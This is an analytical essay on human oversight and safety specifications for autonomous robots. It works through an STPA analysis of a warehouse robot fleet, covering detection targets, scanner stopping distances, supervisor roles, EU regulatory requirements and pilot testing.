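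This reply fits sudden hazards best, because a speed limit set in advance still works when a supervisor would react too late. It also means that questions about an accident go to the people who chose the limits. Baum and colleagues argue that those people owe an explanation even if they did nothing wrong, but deserve blame only if they can neither justify nor excuse what happened. If the linen robot drives over a visitor's foot, whoever set its passing distance would have to explain that choice, and the night supervisor would not have to answer for the accident alone.

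Baum and colleagues wrote the proposal for software, such as an agent that handles someone's email, so it needs changes for physical machines. It relies on repeated inspection and revision, but a hospital can't wait for its robot to injure visitors before correcting the distance at which it passes them. The hospital has to test the first version with dummies and simulations. Baum and colleagues also prefer reasons that other reasons can outweigh to fixed rules. That works for deciding whether to wake a patient, but a scanner that has a tenth of a second to respond needs a fixed distance.

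The third difficulty is assigning responsibility. The analysis covers one person in charge of one or more agents and explicitly leaves out organisations and groups of decision-makers. For a hospital robot, the manufacturer, the hospital and several supervisors would have to agree in advance who is responsible for each limit.

Baum and colleagues admit that written instructions and regular inspections can become "oversight theatre", which looks like control without changing what the system does. This is fairly easy to check for a robot. If someone lowers the speed limit from 1 m/s to 0.5 m/s, an engineer can measure whether every robot slows down. If the robots cannot be made to follow such limits reliably, Baum and colleagues recommend postponing their use, which is right for machines that can injure people faster than anyone can react.

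## A worked specification for a warehouse robot fleet

In March 2026, Negri presented a safety framework for Amazon's warehouse robots at a workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The framework gives enough figures to specify most of the automatic checks but almost none for the supervisor, so a warehouse using it would have to supply the missing figures.

The robots travel at up to 2 m/s in aisles they share with workers, with at most 40 robots in a zone. The calculations here assume that the robots brake at 2 m/s² and that people walk at 1.6 m/s.

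### From losses to requirements

Negri uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding how a machine could cause harm, ideally before anyone builds it. Older methods mostly look for parts that can break. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to a medical robot, explains that many safety problems now come from unsafe interactions between parts that work correctly. Berger, Buysse and colleagues tried the method on mobile factory robots, with and without a human operator, in *Applying STPA on Mixed Fleet Factory Scenarios*.

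*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the work into four steps:

1. **Define losses and hazards.** A loss is something the people involved want to prevent, such as a worker's death. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in the worst surroundings, such as a robot too close to a worker. Inverting the hazard gives a constraint: the robot must keep its distance.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The engineers map who or what gives each command, and what information comes back.
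3. **Find unsafe control actions.** For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if it is missing, if it is given, if it comes at the wrong time, or if it lasts too long or ends too soon.
4. **Explain how each one could happen.** The explanations lead to requirements for the design.

The cause is often an error in the controller's process model, its internal picture of the situation. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft that crashes because such an error leads its computer to switch off the thrusters in the air. This can happen even when the software works exactly as its designers intended.

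According to the *STPA Handbook*, the four questions in step 3 cover every way a command can be unsafe, but engineers can ask them only about hazards and commands they have thought of. *Physical AI* notes that STPA cannot guarantee a complete model. Negri's three hazards concern robots close to people, robots moving fast near people, and robots that enter restricted zones or get stuck. None concerns the load. EHS Today reports that in 2018 a robot at a New Jersey warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. A complete analysis would include a fourth hazard, the release of a harmful substance, and a rule about which goods the robots may carry.

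### A worker the robot does not detect

Suppose a worker in a yellow vest stops in an aisle to read a label, 3 m ahead of a robot travelling at 2 m/s. The robot's perception software, a neural network that combines camera and laser data, has not learned to recognise people in such vests. Negri's analysis leads from the injury to the requirements as follows:

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | A robot injures or kills a worker |
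| Hazard | A robot touches a worker or comes very close |
| Constraint | The robot stays further from every person than its braking distance |
| Unsafe control action | The motion controller gives no stop command while a person is within braking distance |
| Cause | The training data did not match the vests, and no part has failed |
| Requirements | Detect at least 98% of hazards in 50,000 test scenarios, and issue a stop command within 100 ms of detection in 95% of cases |

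The same command can also go missing for other reasons. A passing robot may block the laser for 67 ms, during which the first robot travels 0.13 m. The laser's signal-to-noise ratio may also fall from 35 to 18 decibels, a fiftyfold drop, without setting off an alarm.

The 100 ms limit does not protect the worker in the vest, because it is measured from the moment the robot detects a person. A robot could meet the limit every time and still hit people it fails to detect.

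Negri adds the Runtime Safety Supervisor, a program that checks for unfamiliar images, drift and failing sensors. If it flags the vest, it has 2.0 seconds to slow the robot to 0.5 m/s. The robot could meet that deadline by holding its speed for 1.25 seconds and then braking, but it would hit the worker at about 1.4 m/s. The program may also flag nothing, since one of the unsafe actions in the analysis is a high-confidence misclassification.

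### What a 98% target permits

Suppose the robots detect 98% of hazards, and ten times a day a robot in the fleet must stop for someone. That is 3,650 encounters a year, and the robots would miss the person in 73 of them. Many of those workers would step aside in time, but a safe design cannot depend on that.

The 98% figure does not follow from STPA, a worst-case method that gives no failure rates. Negri does not explain why 98% is enough. The design is also supposed to detect at least 99% of hazards after one sensor has failed, which is higher than the target with every sensor working.

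An average can also hide a serious weakness. If 500 of the 50,000 test scenarios showed workers in yellow vests, the software could miss all 500 and still pass, because the target allows 1,000 misses. The test should set a minimum detection rate for each kind of clothing, posture and lighting.

Under the Machinery Regulation, in the consolidated text from the European Union (2026), an autonomous mobile machine must either work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, or carry devices intended to detect "any human" nearby who could be at risk. Manufacturers must do both if the risk assessment calls for it. Enclosure is impractical where people and robots share the aisles all day. A target that accepts 2% misses is hard to reconcile with a requirement to detect "any human", even though no detector is perfect.

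The robot therefore needs a separate safety-rated scanner that stops it for any object in its path, whether or not the software recognises a person. Negri's design includes a simple proximity check that can trigger an emergency stop, but the slides don't specify a performance level, stopping distance or separate sensor for it. If the check uses the same laser as the perception software, a passing robot can blind both.

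Suppose the added scanner fails in one of 1,000 cases. If its failures are independent of the existing sensor's, the 73 missed encounters a year fall to 0.07, or about one every 14 years. If the cause of the miss also blinds the scanner in 10% of cases, about seven a year remain. Mounting the scanner where a passing robot cannot block both sensors would therefore help much more than buying a more reliable model.

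The scanner's field must cover the distance the robot needs to stop. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a margin of 0.2 m, that distance is 1.4 m at full speed, about 0.6 m at 1 m/s and about 0.35 m at 0.5 m/s. According to ANSI's *ISO 3691-4:2023 Driverless Industrial Trucks*, the standard for these vehicles has a similar rule. The brakes must be able to stop the truck within the range of its personnel detection, and they must also engage if the power fails.

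These fields protect someone standing still. For a person walking towards the robot, the field at full speed would have to extend about 3.2 m, so robots would stop for almost everyone in a shared aisle. At 0.5 m/s the same calculation gives less than 0.9 m, which is a good argument for Negri's limit of 0.5 m/s within 1 m of a person.

### Gaps in the other requirements

Negri also limits the robots to 1.0 m/s within 2 m of a person, and counts a failure to slow down as an unsafe action. None of the eight requirements tests these two limits in ordinary operation. The closest requirement makes a robot slow down only after the monitor detects unfamiliar input, drift or a failing sensor.

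A separate test is necessary because the robot has to start slowing before the person is 2 m away. If the robot and the person are moving towards each other, the gap shrinks by 1.9 m while the robot reacts and slows from 2 to 1 m/s, so it must detect the person at 3.9 m. At a blind corner where it cannot see that far, its map should set a lower speed limit whether or not anyone is there.

The requirements for restarting have a similar gap. One unsafe action is a robot restarting with a worker 0.8 m away because its perception software's confidence level has recovered. Two general requirements are meant to address this case. One calls for live safety indicators and an investigation when they worsen, which comes too late for the worker. The other requires at least 95% of safety interventions to succeed and fewer than 2% to create a new hazard, so one restart in 20 could go wrong. The final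 draft of the truck standard (ISO, 2023) has a clause on avoiding automatic restart. A more specific requirement would keep the robot still until the scanner's field has been clear for 3 seconds and, after any contact, until someone at the scene has released it.

The requirement for lost messages is better. The receiver must acknowledge each safety command within 10 ms, the sender repeats an unacknowledged command up to three times, and every command must arrive within 50 ms. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of failing, all four would fail once in 10,000 commands. But a 50 ms burst of interference would block all four, so the robot also needs a watchdog. In one of Negri's scenarios, interference blocks an emergency stop and the watchdog does not react. Engineers should test the watchdog by jamming the radio.

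Negri says the existing controller meets the 100 ms limit, but two scenarios in the same analysis cast doubt on this. With 15 people and 8 robots in view, the total delay reaches 116 ms even though every component is within its specification. With 50 robots it reaches 180 ms, which exceeds the absolute maximum of 150 ms. The requirement does not count any delay that arises before detection, so the clock should start when a person enters the sensor's range and stop when the brakes engage. The 50-robot scenario also describes a system designed for 20 robots, while the limit for a zone is 40. A cautious operator would admit no more than 20 robots to a zone until it had measured the delay with 40.

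The last requirement calls for an investigation within 24 hours if a safety indicator worsens by more than 5%. That threshold is too high for detection accuracy. In the lighting scenario, accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months, and a 5% decline from the starting value would bring it to 93.3%. If the fall is steady, the investigation begins after about 68 days, when the error rate has grown from 1.8% to 6.7%. A rule that required an investigation when the error rate doubled would start it after about 25 days.

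The comparison also needs a fixed starting point. Accuracy falls by only about 2 percentage points a month in this scenario, so someone comparing each month with the previous one would never see a 5% drop.

### What "manual override" leaves open

In the entry for human oversight under Article 14, Negri states that the human operator keeps supervisory control and has a "manual override capability". The entry does not specify who responds, how quickly they must respond or how many robots they are responsible for.

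The analysis behind it has the same gap. All nine unsafe control actions belong to the robot's software, and none to the human operator, although the *STPA Handbook* treats people as controllers too. The same four questions would have produced requirements for the supervisor:

| Question | What could go wrong | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Is a command missing? | Nobody stops a robot that keeps returning to an aisle where someone is kneeling | An alert after the second return |
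| Is a command harmful? | The supervisor restarts a robot while someone is reaching under its load | Release at the scene after any contact |
| Is the timing wrong? | The supervisor approves a path from an old image | The robot rejects answers based on images more than 1 s old |
| Does it last too long? | An aisle stays closed after a spill, and robots detour past the packing tables | Every closure expires unless someone renews it |

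Negri carried out the analysis on the existing design, so it also leaves out the new monitor's commands. Slowing a robot in the middle of a busy crossing, for example, may create a new hazard. Engineers should repeat the analysis with the monitor and the supervisor included.

The new design gives the human supervisor a live display of detection rates, delays and sensor health. This clearly improves on periodic logs and should help with slow problems such as drift. But a fleet average cannot show that one robot is about to lower a load onto a person, so the supervisor also needs a view of each robot.

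Suppose each of 40 robots needs two minutes of help every four hours. That is 20 minutes of work an hour, which one supervisor can manage. If all 40 robots needed help at once, clearing the requests within 20 minutes would take four people, so the warehouse could train three workers on each shift as deputies.

### The completed specification

When Negri gave the presentation, Article 14 was still due to apply directly to robots like these. In July, the EU moved machinery, including these robots, out of the article's direct scope. This specification therefore uses Article 14 as a design reference for the rules the Commission must write by August 2028 under the amending text (Council of the European Union, 2026). Those rules may well cover these robots, because their learned perception software helps decide when to stop for a person.

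An asterisk marks an assumed value or role that does not come from Negri. The letters refer to the abilities in Article 14(4): (a) understanding and monitoring the system, (b) awareness of automation bias, (c) interpreting output, (d) overriding it and (e) stopping the system.

| Layer | Trigger | Deadline | Action | Safe state | Responsible person | Record kept | Article 14 ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
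| Safety scanner* | Any object within 1.4 m at 2 m/s, 0.6 m at 1 m/s or 0.35 m at 0.5 m/s* | Braking starts within 0.1 s* | Stop, whatever the other software proposes* | Standstill, load held, until the field is clear for 3 s* | Site safety engineer* | Distance, speed and braking time* | None, as it works without a person |
| Perception and speed control | Person within 2 m, within 1 m or within braking distance | Stop command within 100 ms of detection in 95% of cases, 150 ms at most | Limit speed to 1.0 m/s, limit it to 0.5 m/s, or stop | Slow travel or standstill | Manufacturer's perception engineer* | Sensor data, detections, commands and software version* | None, for the same reason |
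| Runtime monitor | Unfamiliar input, drift, failing sensor or unacknowledged command | Slow within 2.0 s; acknowledgement within 10 ms, delivery within 50 ms | Slow to 0.5 m/s, or stop if messages cease* | Slow travel, then a waiting bay after 10 min* | Manufacturer's safety engineer* | Every alarm and lost message* | (a) |
| Supervisor | Monitor alarm, contact, second return to a blocked aisle or 60 s without progress* | Answer within 60 s* | Stop, restart or send to a bay, but never cancel a scanner stop* | Robot stands still, or goes to a bay if nobody answers and the path is clear* | Named shift supervisor for 40 robots, with three deputies* | Screen image, command and times* | (a) to (e) |
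| Audit | Indicator worse by more than 5%, error rate doubled* or any injury* | Investigation within 24 h | Correct the cause or withdraw the robots* | Affected robots limited to 0.5 m/s until the auditor reports* | Warehouse's head of safety* | Findings, decisions and tests of repairs* | (a), and (b) if the auditor samples approvals |

Almost every value in the supervisor's row has an asterisk. From the published framework alone, a buyer would know how quickly a radio message must arrive, but not whether anyone has to answer it.

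The table does not give the scanner a performance level. Level d is a reasonable starting assumption, but the manufacturer should use the level given in the truck standard, ISO 3691-4. Pilz's *Updated edition of ISO 3691-4 published* (2023) explains that the standard sets levels for safety functions such as detecting people.

The EU Machinery Regulation also restricts who may change these values. Manufacturers must set the limits of safety functions in their risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard. A supervisor therefore must not shrink the scanner's field to free a robot that keeps stopping for a pallet. The regulation also requires designs that let users test the safety functions where applicable, so the site safety engineer could check the scanner with a dummy every month.

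### What Amazon has tested

All the performance figures in Negri's requirements are targets, and the slides contain no field results. The slides list the analysis, design and simulation as ongoing and the pilot as "to be scheduled", though their conclusions mention preliminary validation that "demonstrates feasibility". Amazon appears not to have published any pilot results as of early December 2026.

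Negri plans more than 10,000 simulated scenarios, then a 30-day pilot with 10 robots, and then at least six months with 120. Checking the detection target would require 50,000 scenarios. Ten robots running day and night for 30 days accumulate 7,200 robot-hours, so by the 3/N rule a pilot without injuries would be compatible with a rate as high as one injury every 2,400 robot-hours. The pilot could still measure stopping times, false stops and the supervisor's response to unannounced alarms.

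Amazon could test the missed-worker hazard before letting anyone into the aisles. Engineers would switch off the perception software's stop command, place a dummy in a yellow vest in the robot's path, and check whether the scanner stops the robot. By the same rule, 300 independent trials without a failure would show that the scanner probably fails in fewer than 1% of such cases. They should repeat the trials with a crouching dummy, a dirty sensor and a second robot passing in front, because these conditions could make both the scanner and the perception software fail at once.
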